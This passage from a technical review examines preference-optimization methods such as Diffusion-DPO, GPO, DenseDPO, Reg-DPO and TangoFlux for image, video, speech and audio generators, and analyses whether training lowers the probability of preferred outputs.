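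All these scores come from automatic scorers rather than human raters. PickScore is a particularly weak check on models trained on Pick-a-Pic because it was trained on the same collection of choices. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) did use human raters, comparing SDXL trained with its own method, APO, against the original SDXL and a version trained with Diffusion-DPO. Raters preferred APO's images in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality. Training with APO also took about half as long as training with Diffusion-DPO.

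### Changing the comparison itself

Other methods change what the model compares, or when the comparison takes effect. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), the method of Chen and colleagues, ranks many images at once. The model generates 32 images for a prompt, and an automatic scorer gives each a reward $r_i$. If the task is to draw a certain number of objects, for example, the scorer is an object detector that counts them. GPO converts each reward into a standardized weight and minimizes

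$$\sum_i A_i\,\big[d_\theta(x_i) - d_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_i)\big], \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four images have rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Their weights are about 1.7, $-0.5$, $-0.6$ and $-0.6$, so GPO mainly trains the model to favor the first image. Pairwise DPO would give the trivial difference between the last two images as much importance as the first image's lead.

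GPO also avoids the averaging problem described above, because it has no sigmoid to give some timesteps more weight than others. In a group of two, the images' weights are equal and opposite, so a small step on the full loss can't shrink the average margin. But nothing reduces the push once the margin is large. GPO's loss can fall without limit as the error on low-scoring images rises, whereas the DPO loss flattens out as the margin grows. The two losses differ in this way even though Chen and colleagues present GPO's loss as equivalent to a sum of pairwise DPO losses. They rely on a low learning rate to keep the model from collapsing.

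With this method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 61.1% at counting and from 12.8% to 28.1% at rendering requested text. Wan2.1, a smaller model, improved from 29.3% to 52.2% at counting, but only from 1.1% to 2.3% at text. It almost never rendered text correctly before training, so it had few correct examples among its own images to learn from. On SDXL, GPO reached an ImageReward score of 1.29, against 0.99 for Diffusion-DPO. The main experiments measure these scores but not the denoising loss of the high-scoring images, so they don't show whether that loss fell.

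Kim and colleagues keep the pairs but change the prediction targets. In Diffusion-DPO, the target is the noise that the developers added to a finished image. Kim and colleagues argue that this differs from what the model does when it generates, so they take their targets from the predictions of two other models. In one version, they fine-tune one copy of the generator on Pick-a-Pic's preferred images and another on the rejected ones. They then train the model to imitate the first copy's prediction for the noised preferred image and move away from the second copy's prediction for the noised rejected one. On SDXL, this raised the HPS v2 score, here on a scale 100 times larger, from 27.89 to 29.09, compared with 28.55 for Diffusion-DPO.

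A second version needs no human choices. Both targets come from the reference model, which receives the full prompt for the preferred image and a prompt with 40% to 70% of its tokens removed for the rejected one. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this version raised the GenEval score from 0.42 to 0.50, while Diffusion-DPO reached 0.48 with the same pairs. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real photographs, rose from 13.1 to 16.4 with this version and to 18.0 with Diffusion-DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the rise to a mismatch between the training images and the photographs.

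This second version can't raise the preferred score. Its target for the preferred image is the reference model's own prediction, which the trained model matches perfectly at the start. The preferred term therefore starts at its best possible value, and the whole margin must come from the rejected term. Kim and colleagues mainly report benchmark scores, which don't measure how far the preferred term moved from its starting value.

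Jiang and colleagues postpone the comparison until generation. They treat preference as a kind of prompt and apply the formula of classifier-free guidance. In their contrastive version, they fine-tune one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected images, both with the ordinary denoising loss. At each generation step, the sampler adds the difference between their predictions to that of the original model:

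$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-})$$

The simpler version instead uses the difference between a Diffusion-DPO model and the original. In both versions, the user can adjust $w$ without further training. Values up to about 6 generally improved the scores, and higher values made them worse.

In the contrastive version, neither fine-tuned copy has a rejected term in its loss, so what the first copy learns can't be spoiled by a push away from rejected images. But the subtraction can still work against a preferred image. Suppose that, because preferred and rejected images have a lot in common, fine-tuning raises the image's log-probability by 2 in the copy trained on preferred images and by 3 in the copy trained on rejected ones. The guidance formula then disfavors the image, to the extent that guided sampling follows the formula's distribution.

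Averaged over six automatic scorers and two sets of prompts, the contrastive version's images beat the original SDXL's 70.8% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the simpler version and 65.2% for the published Diffusion-DPO model. Running an extra model slows generation, and the simpler version takes twice as long as an ordinary model. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by merging the models into one, applying a similar formula to their parameters. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the merged form of the simpler version had an average win rate of 76.9%, against 66.3% for Diffusion-DPO.

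Jiang and colleagues tracked preferred and rejected samples separately, but only in a toy experiment. They trained a small diffusion model on points in a plane that formed eight clusters, labeled four clusters as preferred, and applied Diffusion-DPO. As training continued, the samples became unbalanced and collapsed onto part of the data. They conclude that with a large $\beta$, the probabilities of preferred and rejected points both fell. However, they define the plotted quantities as negative log-probabilities and report that both decreased, which would mean that both probabilities rose. The collapse is clear from the samples, but the experiment does not establish whether the preferred points became less probable.

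## Training video generators

A video generator usually works like an image generator that denoises all the frames of a clip together. A video's score is still the drop in its denoising loss relative to the reference model, now averaged over every frame, so Diffusion-DPO needs no new mathematics. Videos are harder to compare than images, though, because a single label has to cover the whole clip, which can match the prompt but have poor motion, or look fine for three seconds before an extra arm appears on a person.

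Preference learning on video also takes more time and memory. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that CogVideoX, an open video generator, needs 550 seconds on an H100 chip to make one 720p video. For *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators took about 10 days to label 9,788 pairs of generated videos, and only 10.9% of the pairs had both a clear difference and a good preferred video. Training also requires keeping a frozen reference model in memory, and current video generators often exceed 10 billion parameters.

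### Separate labels for separate qualities

One response is to ask annotators about each quality separately. *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 51,691 human comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used several video generators to make 57,333 videos from 14,711 prompts. About 45% of the prompts came from real users of video generators, and the researchers constructed the rest. Nearly half of all the prompts could lead to a harmful video.

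Crowdworkers compared two videos for the same prompt on instruction following, correctness (whether things look and move as they should), informativeness and aesthetics, and then chose the more helpful one. They also checked each video against 12 categories of harm, such as violence and animal abuse, and chose the safer one. They judged each video together with its prompt, because a clip that is harmless by itself can be harmful as a response to some requests. On potentially harmful prompts, the more helpful video was the less safe one 53% of the time. With a single label, each annotator would have had to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

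Dai and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harmlessness, both with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model agreed with crowdworkers 65% of the time, and the cost model 72%. To improve a video generator, they had it make several videos per prompt, scored these with a weighted sum of the two models' outputs, and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. They used the same method to train a language model that rewrites prompts. The generated videos became clearly more helpful, but their harmlessness changed little. One difficulty is that a video generator has no obvious way to decline a request and explain why, as a chatbot can.

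The margin theorem is therefore relevant to SafeSora's two scoring models but not to its generator, which never trains on a rejected video. A small step of ordinary fine-tuning lowers the denoising loss on the video it uses, but that video is the one the scoring models rated highest, and perhaps no annotator preferred it.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) collected 182,000 comparisons of videos from 12 generators. Annotators judged visual quality, motion quality and fidelity to the prompt separately, choosing a winner or declaring a tie on each. They also rated each video from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on the comparisons predicted preferences better than models trained on the ratings, because annotators could often choose between two videos they had given the same rating.

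Liu, Liu and colleagues also adapted Diffusion-DPO to flow-matching video generators. The exact derivation multiplies $\beta$ by $(1-t)^2$, as it does for images, but in their experiments this led to reward hacking and visual artifacts. The factor is so small at high noise levels that the model needs a much larger difference in velocity error to reach the same margin, which may explain the overfitting they found there. Their method, Flow-DPO, keeps $\beta$ constant, which made training more stable and improved all three qualities.

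Other developers combine the qualities into one automatic score. In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated four videos for each of 10,000 prompts and scored them with OmniScore, a weighted sum of seven measures that include image quality, smoothness, amount of motion and fidelity to the prompt. For each prompt, they treated the highest-scoring video as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In training, they gave more weight to pairs with unusual scores, which tend to be the clearest.

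This raised the open generator VideoCrafter2's total score on VBench, a standard automatic benchmark, from 80.4 to 81.9. DPO without the extra weighting reached 80.9. Fine-tuning on the preferred videos alone lowered the score to 78.8, and the same approach had also harmed SDXL. How one combines the qualities also matters. When Liu, Wu and colleagues instead chose 10,000 pairs for each of four separate qualities and trained on all 40,000, the score fell from the original 80.4 to 78.3. A video that wins on one quality can lose on another, so these pairs probably gave the model conflicting training signals.

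VideoDPO improved VideoCrafter2 mainly in what its videos showed. The score for correct scenes rose from 55 to 71, and the score for showing several requested objects from 41 to 52. But motion smoothness fell from 97.7 to 92.2, and dynamic degree, which measures the amount of motion, fell from 42.5 to 32.6. Dynamic degree rose for the other two generators tested.

### The slow-motion bias

In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) trace such losses of motion to how developers make pairs. The usual method generates two videos for a prompt from independent random noise, so their layout and movement can differ greatly. Current generators make clean slow-motion clips easily but often produce distorted limbs or flicker in fast ones. Annotators then tend to choose a nearly still clip without artifacts over one with the requested motion but some visible errors. DPO on these choices therefore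 trains the generator to produce less motion.

They tested this with their own text-to-video model. They generated two five-second videos for each of 30,000 prompts, and human labels gave about 10,000 pairs with a clear winner. After Flow-DPO training on these pairs, almost every measure of quality improved, but dynamic degree fell from 83.7 to 72.6 on MotionBench, their set of 419 prompts about people in motion. It fell less, from 84.2 to 80.3, on VideoJAM-bench, another set of prompts with difficult motion.

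The bias can also pass into reward models. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame. VisionReward, a model trained on human preferences, favored the frozen copy about 70% of the time. VideoReward, from Liu, Liu and colleagues, did so less than 21% of the time. VisionReward uses people's overall choices to learn how much weight to give each quality, while VideoReward averages its separate scores. This is evidence for labeling qualities separately, though the two models also differ in other ways.

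To remove the bias, Wu and colleagues made both videos from the same real one. They mixed the real video $x$ with two different draws of noise,

$$x^0_\eta = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^0, \qquad x^1_\eta = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^1$$

and had the generator denoise each mixture. They drew $\eta$ at random between 0.65 and 0.8. At 0.75, for example, the real video has a weight of only a quarter, but this is enough to fix the overall movement, which the earliest denoising steps determine. The two results move alike and differ in details such as hands and faces, so annotators can no longer favor the slower one. It also takes less computation, since the generator skips the noisiest steps.

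Training with Flow-DPO on these pairs, a method called StructuralDPO, kept much more of the motion, but the videos looked worse and matched their prompts less well than those from DPO on independent pairs.

### Why similar videos make harder pairs

The one-step condition helps explain this loss of quality. Making both videos from one source keeps the label from favoring slow motion, but it also makes the videos more alike, and when outputs are similar, the lift and the drag almost cancel.

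In a region that the two videos share, the model's error at one pixel might be 0.20 for the preferred video and 0.21 for the rejected one. If we treat the predictions as directly adjustable, the lift is $0.20^2 = 0.0400$ and the drag is $0.20 \times 0.21 = 0.0420$. The drag is larger, so the step makes the model slightly worse at this pixel of the preferred video. If the two errors were swapped, the step would make it better.

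Wu and colleagues argue that the model usually has a larger error on the rejected video, even in regions that look the same in both videos, because artifacts in one place disturb the model's predictions elsewhere. These regions mostly come from the real source video, so DPO can make the model unlearn realistic content. Many implementations also add the same noise to both videos, which makes the imbalance arise at every training step instead of only on average.

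They tested the premise on images, using FLUX.1-dev. They took 5,195 real images, blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each, and measured the denoising error outside the patch, where the image was unchanged. The error was higher for the blurred images and grew with the strength of the blur. The experiment involved no preference training, so it demonstrates the imbalance but not the unlearning. In one of their examples, StructuralDPO produced oversaturated frames. Oversaturation also occurs in image generators trained with Diffusion-DPO when their loss on preferred images rises. This suggests the video model may have the same problem, but they did not measure its loss on preferred videos.

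### A label for every second

DenseDPO keeps the similar pairs and adds more detailed labels. Because the two videos move in step, annotators can compare them second by second. For each one-second segment $f$, the label $l_f$ is $+1$ if the first video is better, $-1$ if the second is better and 0 for a tie. With $s_f$ for the score of a segment, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_f l_f\,\big[s_f(x^0) - s_f(x^1)\big]\Big)$$

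In more than 60% of the pairs, each video won at least one segment. With a single label, such a pair would either be discarded as a tie or train the model to reproduce the winner's bad seconds along with its good ones. More than 80% of the pairs had at least one segment with a clear winner, whereas only about a third were usable with whole-video labels. Wu and colleagues labeled 10,000 pairs by segment, which took about as much annotation time as 30,000 whole-video labels.

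The table shows the results on MotionBench, with VisionReward scores in the last three columns. The second row is for the model after ordinary fine-tuning on about 55,000 real videos. The prompts and source videos came from this same pool.

| Training | Pairs labeled | Dynamic degree | Fidelity to prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.7 | 0.261 | 0.112 | 0.154 |
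| Fine-tuning on real videos | | 84.9 | 0.273 | 0.105 | 0.129 |
| DPO, independent pairs | 30,000 | 72.6 | 0.355 | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| StructuralDPO | 30,000 | 80.0 | 0.347 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| DenseDPO | 10,000 | 84.7 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.232 |

DenseDPO kept the original amount of motion and matched or nearly matched ordinary DPO on everything else. Human evaluators who compared videos for the VideoJAM-bench prompts also saw much more motion in DenseDPO's videos and rated the two methods about equal otherwise. Better annotation does not explain the gain over StructuralDPO, because when Wu and colleagues turned the segment labels into one label per video by majority vote, they got about the same result as with StructuralDPO's own labels.

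Short segments are also easier for a model to judge. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with people on SafeSora's video preferences was low and approached chance as it saw more frames. In the DenseDPO experiments, the newer GPT o3 agreed with human choices 53% of the time on whole videos but 70% on one-second segments. Taking a majority vote over its segment labels raised its agreement on whole videos to 71%. With GPT's labels and 5.5 times as many videos, DenseDPO scored 0.368 for visual quality on VideoJAM-bench, close to the 0.376 it scored with human labels.

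A tied segment contributes nothing to the loss, so training does not favor either video in the seconds where they look equally good. This reduces the unlearning problem but does not eliminate it. If a hand is distorted in the third second, the label for that second still covers the whole frame, including the background that the videos share. Wu and colleagues note that labels for each pixel would be ideal.

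Segment labels also change what monotonicity means, since a pair may have preferred segments but no preferred video. One can treat all the winning segments as one output and all the losing segments as another. For any one noise draw, the formula above then has the general form of Bareilles and colleagues. A small step on it widens the total margin unless the margin's gradient is zero. But Wu and colleagues' published pseudocode applies the sigmoid to each frame separately and averages the results, so the total margin can shrink, as it can when Diffusion-DPO averages over timesteps. They do not discuss this difference between the formula and the pseudocode.

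Updating all of the model's parameters made training unstable and led to reward hacking, so Wu and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and stopped early.

### Real videos as the preferred output

Several methods replace human comparisons with the assumption that a real video is better than a generated or damaged one. Du and colleagues use a real clip as the preferred video. For the rejected video, the model generates the same scene from a frame of the clip and a text prompt.

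Cheng and colleagues make the rejected video by playing a real one backward, shuffling short blocks of its frames, blurring it, shifting its colors or adding noise, so they don't need to generate any videos for training. The edits take almost no computation, and each targets a known fault. When they trained a CogVideoX model with 2 billion parameters on spatial edits alone, its pictures became clearer, but a walking woman's legs moved wrongly. With temporal edits alone, her movement was smoother, but the picture was blurry. Combining the two kinds of edit improved both clarity and movement.

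In a study with 30 participants, the combined method raised the average rating for motion from 2.32 to 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for ordinary fine-tuning. Visual quality rose from 3.12 to 3.51, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 2.98. The method adds the ordinary denoising loss on the real video to the DPO loss. This supervised term probably matters because a reversed clip contains the same frames as the original, so the gradients from the two clips may nearly cancel in the DPO loss. But the study did not test DPO without the supervised term, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

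Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, use real videos to teach physics. From a collection of 433,000 videos, they selected 21,000 varied real ones in which phenomena such as collisions, melting or reflection should be prominent. Ordinary DPO worked better with this selection than with the whole collection. Their method, PhysHPO, then adds up four comparisons:

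- **Whole video:** the real video against generated ones, made from either the full prompt or a prompt with words masked out.
- **Boundary frames:** the real video against a copy with its first and last two frames replaced.
- **Motion:** structural information such as optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves, from the real video against the same information from a generated one.
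- **Caption:** the real video with its correct caption against the same video with a caption altered to describe a generated one.

On VideoPhy, a benchmark of how solids and fluids interact, the 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX scored 39.6 before training, 41.3 after DPO on the selected videos and 45.9 after PhysHPO. With only the whole-video comparison, it scored 41.9. Adding the boundary frames raised this to 43.6, adding motion to 45.1, and adding captions to 45.9. The largest of these three gains came from a comparison between two almost identical videos. Such pairs can evidently be useful despite the risk to the preferred video's own score, perhaps because they isolate what the model should learn. The caption comparison has the same weakness as mDPO's image comparison, since the model can get worse at denoising the real video under both captions.

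Under all three methods, a model could also widen the margin by learning subtle statistical differences between real, edited and generated videos instead of differences in quality. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave the two videos in a pair different values of $\eta$. The video that stayed closer to the real one was usually better, and the DPO loss quickly became low, but the generated videos did not improve.

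### Who has measured the preferred video?

Du and colleagues address the preferred video's own loss most directly. They define the Win Gap as the preferred video's denoising error under the trained model minus its error under the reference model, which should be negative. They describe how plain DPO can raise the errors on both videos, with the rejected video's error rising faster, until the model collapses and produces blurry, grid-like artifacts. They expect the problem to be worse for outputs with more dimensions, such as video, but their argument, that entropy favors larger errors, is informal.

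Their remedy, Reg-DPO, adds the preferred video's error $d_\theta(x^w)$ to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(s(x^w) - s(x^l)\big) + r\,d_\theta(x^w)$$

They recommend setting $r$ equal to the weight that DPO gives the pair at that moment, which is $\beta$ times 1 minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The preferred video's gradient then counts twice as much as the rejected one's, just as it would if the push on the rejected video were halved. By the one-step condition, the preferred video does not get worse as long as the inner product of the two gradients is below twice the squared length of its own gradient. In the example with errors of 0.20 and 0.21, the doubled lift of 0.080 exceeds the drag of 0.042. The preferred video still gets worse if the rejected gradient points the same way and is more than twice as long.

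This setting also weakens one of the stated reasons for the term. Du and colleagues want the term to keep supporting the preferred video after DPO's own weight is almost zero, but if $r$ equals that weight, the support fades too, whereas a constant $r$ would maintain it. They report that larger values of $r$ made training more stable and improved the results, with little further benefit beyond the recommended setting. They also report that Reg-DPO outperformed existing methods in human comparisons and on VBench.

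The other methods provide much less information about the preferred video:

| Method | Preferred video | Supervised term in the loss | Preferred video's own denoising loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDPO | Generated | No | Not reported |
| Flow-DPO | Generated | No | Not given with the method |
| DenseDPO | Generated from a real video, labeled by segment | No | Not reported |
| Discriminator-free DPO | Real | Yes | Not in the main text |
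| PhysHPO | Real | No | Not in the main text |
| Reg-DPO | Real | Yes | Defined as the Win Gap; described as able to rise under plain DPO |

For VideoDPO and DenseDPO, nobody has published a measurement of whether training made the preferred videos easier or harder to denoise. Their benchmark scores can't settle this, since a generator can improve while its loss on the videos in the training pairs rises. The measurement would take almost no extra computation, because DenseDPO's pseudocode already computes the change in error for each video in a pair before keeping only the difference. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists instability and high cost among the usual problems of preference training for video.

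## Training sound, speech and music generators

Some sound generators produce audio tokens in sequence, so DPO works on them as it does on text models. Others, including many that make sound effects and music, use diffusion or flow matching, so DPO uses the denoising loss in place of exact probabilities. Researchers have measured how training affects the preferred output in both cases, using exact probabilities for speech and denoising losses for sound effects.

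### Real speech against generated speech

A codec compresses a recording into discrete tokens and turns tokens back into sound. *SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a speech generator that uses a codec with eight layers of tokens. One model writes the first layer from the text, token by token, and a second model fills in the other seven. The second model learned from the tokens of real speech, but in use it receives the first model's tokens, which are different, and this mismatch makes the speech worse. The word error rate, which is the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, was 5.9% when the second model started from real first-layer tokens and 7.2% when it started from generated ones.

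Zhang and colleagues used preference training to bring the first model's tokens closer to real ones. For each of 50,000 transcripts from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech, they paired the tokens of the real recording (preferred) with the tokens the model produced for the same text (rejected). Nobody chose between them, since people can't judge a list of codec tokens. To check the pairs, they turned 100 of them back into sound. Listeners preferred the audio from real tokens in 71% of cases and the audio from generated tokens in 8%, and called the rest a tie.

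They compared four ways to use these pairs: DPO, reinforcement learning with a reward model, best-of-N sampling, and chain of hindsight. Best-of-N sampling generates several candidates and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Chain of hindsight trains on both halves of each pair under instructions to produce "high-quality" or "low-quality" speech, and afterwards always requests high quality. They ran DPO in rounds, each time using the latest model to generate new rejected tokens. The table shows their results on LibriSpeech, where six listeners rated quality and similarity to the requested voice from 1 to 5.

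| Training | Word error rate | Quality | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| More fine-tuning on the real speech | 8.0% | 3.07 | 3.13 |
| Chain of hindsight | 7.3% | 3.33 | 3.47 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 8.0% | 3.40 | 3.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1% | 3.60 | 3.87 |
| DPO, one round | 6.7% | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| DPO, three rounds | 6.0% | 3.73 | 3.93 |
| Real recordings | 4.0% | 4.40 | 4.06 |

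Fine-tuning on the preferred speech alone made the model slightly worse, so the gains from DPO came from the comparison rather than from additional training on real speech. One round of DPO reduced the errors but did not change the quality rating. Three rounds gave the best results in the table, although listeners still rated reinforcement learning higher on a second test with unfamiliar speakers.

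A fourth round of DPO made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the generated speech had become too similar to the real speech by then. This would fit the one-step condition, but they report no probabilities, so it is unknown whether the real speech became less probable in that round or in the earlier rounds that helped.

### The probability of preferred speech

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured those probabilities in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* Their pairs follow the same design, with the model's own speech as the rejected output. The preferred speech came from an "expert", either real recordings or Qwen3-TTS, a larger speech generator. They trained two models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, and recorded how the log-probability of a fixed set of expert utterances changed. One of the losses they compared with DPO is APO-zero. It has separate terms for the preferred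 and rejected scores, so it falls outside the general form of Bareilles and colleagues.

| Model and expert | Loss | Change in log-probability of expert speech, per token | Word error rate, LibriTTS | Word error rate, Seed-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, untrained | | | 3.87% | 4.27% |
| with recordings | DPO | −0.348 | 4.59% | 6.33% |
| with recordings | APO-zero | +0.083 | 3.73% | 3.70% |
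| with Qwen3-TTS | DPO | −0.318 | 3.27% | 2.60% |
| with Qwen3-TTS | APO-zero | +0.152 | 3.32% | 2.65% |
| GPT-SoVITS, untrained | | | 9.50% | 4.27% |
| with recordings | DPO | −0.685 | 18.12% | 5.25% |
| with recordings | APO-zero | +0.138 | 11.78% | 3.83% |
| with Qwen3-TTS | DPO | −0.033 | 7.54% | 4.46% |
| with Qwen3-TTS | APO-zero | +0.235 | 6.73% | 4.00% |

DPO made the expert speech less probable on average in all four settings. A fall of 0.348 in log-probability per token makes a 200-token clip about $10^{30}$ times less probable. With CosyVoice and real recordings, none of the expert utterances gained probability under DPO, whereas 99.8% did under APO-zero. The log-probability of the model's own earlier speech fell much more under DPO, by 1.448 per token, so the margin between the two grew. The same likelihood displacement occurs in text.

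The effect on speech quality depended on the source of the expert speech. CosyVoice made more errors after DPO on real recordings and fewer after DPO on Qwen3-TTS speech, even though the probability of the expert speech fell almost as much in the second case. Raising that probability didn't guarantee fewer errors either. After training with APO-zero, GPT-SoVITS assigned the recordings a higher probability, but its error rate on LibriTTS rose from 9.50% to 11.78%.

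Part of the explanation may be that expert speech has to be encoded in the student's own tokens. When Vu and colleagues encoded Qwen3-TTS speech in CosyVoice's tokens and decoded it again, its error rate was 2.9%, still well below the 4.2% for CosyVoice's own speech. Real recordings, however, lost most of their advantage when re-encoded, so the preferred output was hardly more intelligible than the rejected one and DPO had little difference to learn from. This can't be the full explanation, because APO-zero reduced CosyVoice's errors using the same recordings.

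They also tried to make the preferred speech more like the student's own output. In the first half of training, the expert supplied the opening 60% or 80% of CosyVoice's preferred tokens and the student generated the rest. The second half paired complete expert clips with newly generated rejected ones. With recordings, this reduced the loss of probability under DPO from 0.348 to 0.225 per token and lowered the LibriTTS error rate from 4.59% to 4.26%, still above the untrained model's. With Qwen3-TTS, it halved the loss of probability but raised the error rate from 3.27% to 4.27%, eliminating the gain from training.

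A large enough fall did coincide with a collapse in intelligibility. When Vu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 for CosyVoice and real recordings, the expert speech lost 3.473 per token under DPO, and the LibriTTS error rate reached 29.78%. With APO-zero, the error rate stayed at 3.77%. All these evaluations used software rather than listeners, and intelligibility is only one part of quality. For example, DPO with Qwen3-TTS reduced CosyVoice's errors but made the voice slightly less like the requested one.

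Letting the model generate both clips in each pair avoids the need for speech from other sources. Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026) did this in *AlignDPO*, using a 530-million-parameter model that sometimes skipped, repeated or added words. The model generated 20 to 30 candidates for each text, and automatic checks picked a clean one and a faulty one. DPO on 156,000 such pairs cut the word error rate from 14.2% to 7.0%. Adding a training term, applied only to the preferred clips, reduced it to 5.2%. This term trains the few attention heads that link sound to text to move through the text in order. Unlike the anchor in mDPO, it rewards this ordered attention rather than the probability of the preferred clip. People who labeled 53 clips from each system found skipped, repeated or added words in 24 clips from the original model, 10 after plain DPO and 5 with the extra term.

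### TangoFlux

TangoFlux, the best-documented case for sound effects, is a flow-matching model with 515 million parameters that generates up to 30 seconds of audio from a written description. In *TangoFlux*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) argue that preference pairs are hard to obtain for such sounds because a description has no single correct recording and audio-language models give noisy judgments. Two datasets already existed, BATON and Audio-Alpaca. BATON's annotators marked whether each clip matched its prompt, so a matching clip can be paired with a non-matching one. Audio-Alpaca comes from the work on Tango 2, an earlier diffusion model whose developers applied Diffusion-DPO to pairs chosen for how well the audio fits the text.

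TangoFlux instead makes its own pairs with CLAP, a model that turns both text and audio into vectors. The more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, the better the clip should match the description. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts from a pool of 45,000 and have the current model generate five clips for each.
2. Rank the five clips by their CLAP similarity to the prompt, and take the best as preferred and the worst as rejected.
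3. Train on these pairs for eight passes, with the model from the start of the round as the reference model.

TangoFlux's loss adds the preferred clip's own error to the flow-matching form of Diffusion-DPO. Reg-DPO later used the same two terms for video, but it made the weight on the added error follow DPO's own weight instead of keeping it constant as TangoFlux does.

The table gives automatic scores on AudioCaps, a standard set of captioned sounds. The Fréchet distance measures how far the generated clips as a group are from real recordings. The divergence in the last column compares an audio tagger's labels for a generated clip with its labels for the real one. Lower is better for both.

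| Training of TangoFlux | CLAP similarity | Fréchet distance | Label divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.431 | 80.2 | 1.22 |
| One round on BATON | 0.437 | 80.5 | 1.20 |
| One round on Audio-Alpaca | 0.448 | 80.0 | 1.20 |
| One round on its own pairs | 0.453 | 79.1 | 1.18 |
| Full training, new pairs each round | 0.480 | 75.1 | 1.15 |

After one round, training TangoFlux on its own pairs worked only slightly better than training it on Audio-Alpaca. Most of the improvement came in later rounds, which used new pairs that a fixed dataset can't provide. Tango 2 did worse than TangoFlux on similarity (0.447) and Fréchet distance (108.4), but slightly better on label divergence (1.11).

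Listeners also rated TangoFlux highest. At least four annotators scored each clip for sound quality and relevance to its prompt. The 50 prompts were difficult, and each described several events. Hung and colleagues converted the scores to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. TangoFlux reached 1,501 for quality and 1,628 for relevance, compared with 1,419 and 1,507 for Tango 2. Stable Audio Open and AudioLDM 2 were further behind on relevance. But the listeners did not hear the version of TangoFlux from before preference training. That version already had a lower Fréchet distance than all three competitors, so it is unclear from the ratings how much of the lead came from preference training.

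### Why new pairs helped

Hung and colleagues repeated the training but reused the first round's pairs in every later round. CLAP similarity peaked by the second round and then declined, while the label divergence rose. By the last round, both were worse than after the first. With new pairs each round, similarity kept rising until the fourth round, and the divergence trended downward throughout.

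They attribute the decline to overoptimization, in which a model keeps improving on its training signal after it has stopped improving at the task, and point to the changing reference model. The loss could explain this. As the margin on a pair grows within a round, DPO pushes on it less. At the start of the next round, the current model becomes the reference, so every score returns to zero and the push returns to full strength. If the pairs are reused, the model therefore keeps moving in a direction it has already learned. New pairs come from the current model, so they show which of the clips it makes now are better, and faults it no longer produces drop out of the data.

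SpeechAlign updated only the rejected samples in its pairs and kept using real recordings as the preferred ones. This worked well for three rounds, but the difference between the two shrank as the model improved. In TangoFlux, the preferred and rejected samples improve together.

### Both losses rose

To test the added term, Hung and colleagues trained with and without it on fixed pairs from the original model. In both cases, the average error rose every round on both the preferred and the rejected clips, and the gap between the two averages widened. Individual monotonicity, as measured by denoising loss, therefore failed for sound effects too, even with the term designed to prevent this.

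The term did slow the rise in errors, which grew faster after the third round without it. It also kept the gap smaller. The model trained with the term had better CLAP similarity, and the other two measures were about the same.

The added term's small weight may explain why it didn't stop the rise. If $\beta$ is 2,000, a typical value for such models, DPO's weight on a pair is 1,000 at the start of a round. The added term has a weight of 1, so it strengthens the lift by only a thousandth and barely changes the one-step condition. The two weights become equal only when the margin reaches about 7.6, by which point DPO has almost stopped pushing on the pair. If this explanation is right, the term would matter most late in training, which is when the two sets of curves separated. Reg-DPO's weight avoids the problem because it doubles the lift at every stage.

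Hung and colleagues report that benchmark scores improved while both errors rose. The evidence for this is less clear because these runs used fixed pairs. In the other experiment, similarity peaked by the second round with fixed pairs, so some of the later rise in the errors may have accompanied a decline in similarity. The curves also don't cover the new pairs that produced the final model.

Some rise in the denoising error on preferred clips is to be expected even if training improves the model. Each preferred clip was only the best of five that the original model generated. A model is good at denoising clips it would generate itself. As training leads it to generate better clips, its old ones, even the top-ranked ones, can become less typical of its output and so harder to denoise. Hung and colleagues add that classifier-free guidance makes it unclear what a rising error implies for the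 clips users hear.

### CLAP as a judge

TangoFlux ranks its clips using similarity scores from one version of CLAP and evaluates the result with another from the same family. Using a second version prevents the generator from scoring well just by exploiting a quirk of one network, but related versions can share errors. For instance, if both score clips too highly when the named sound is loud and constant, training will produce more such clips and the evaluation will wrongly show an improvement.

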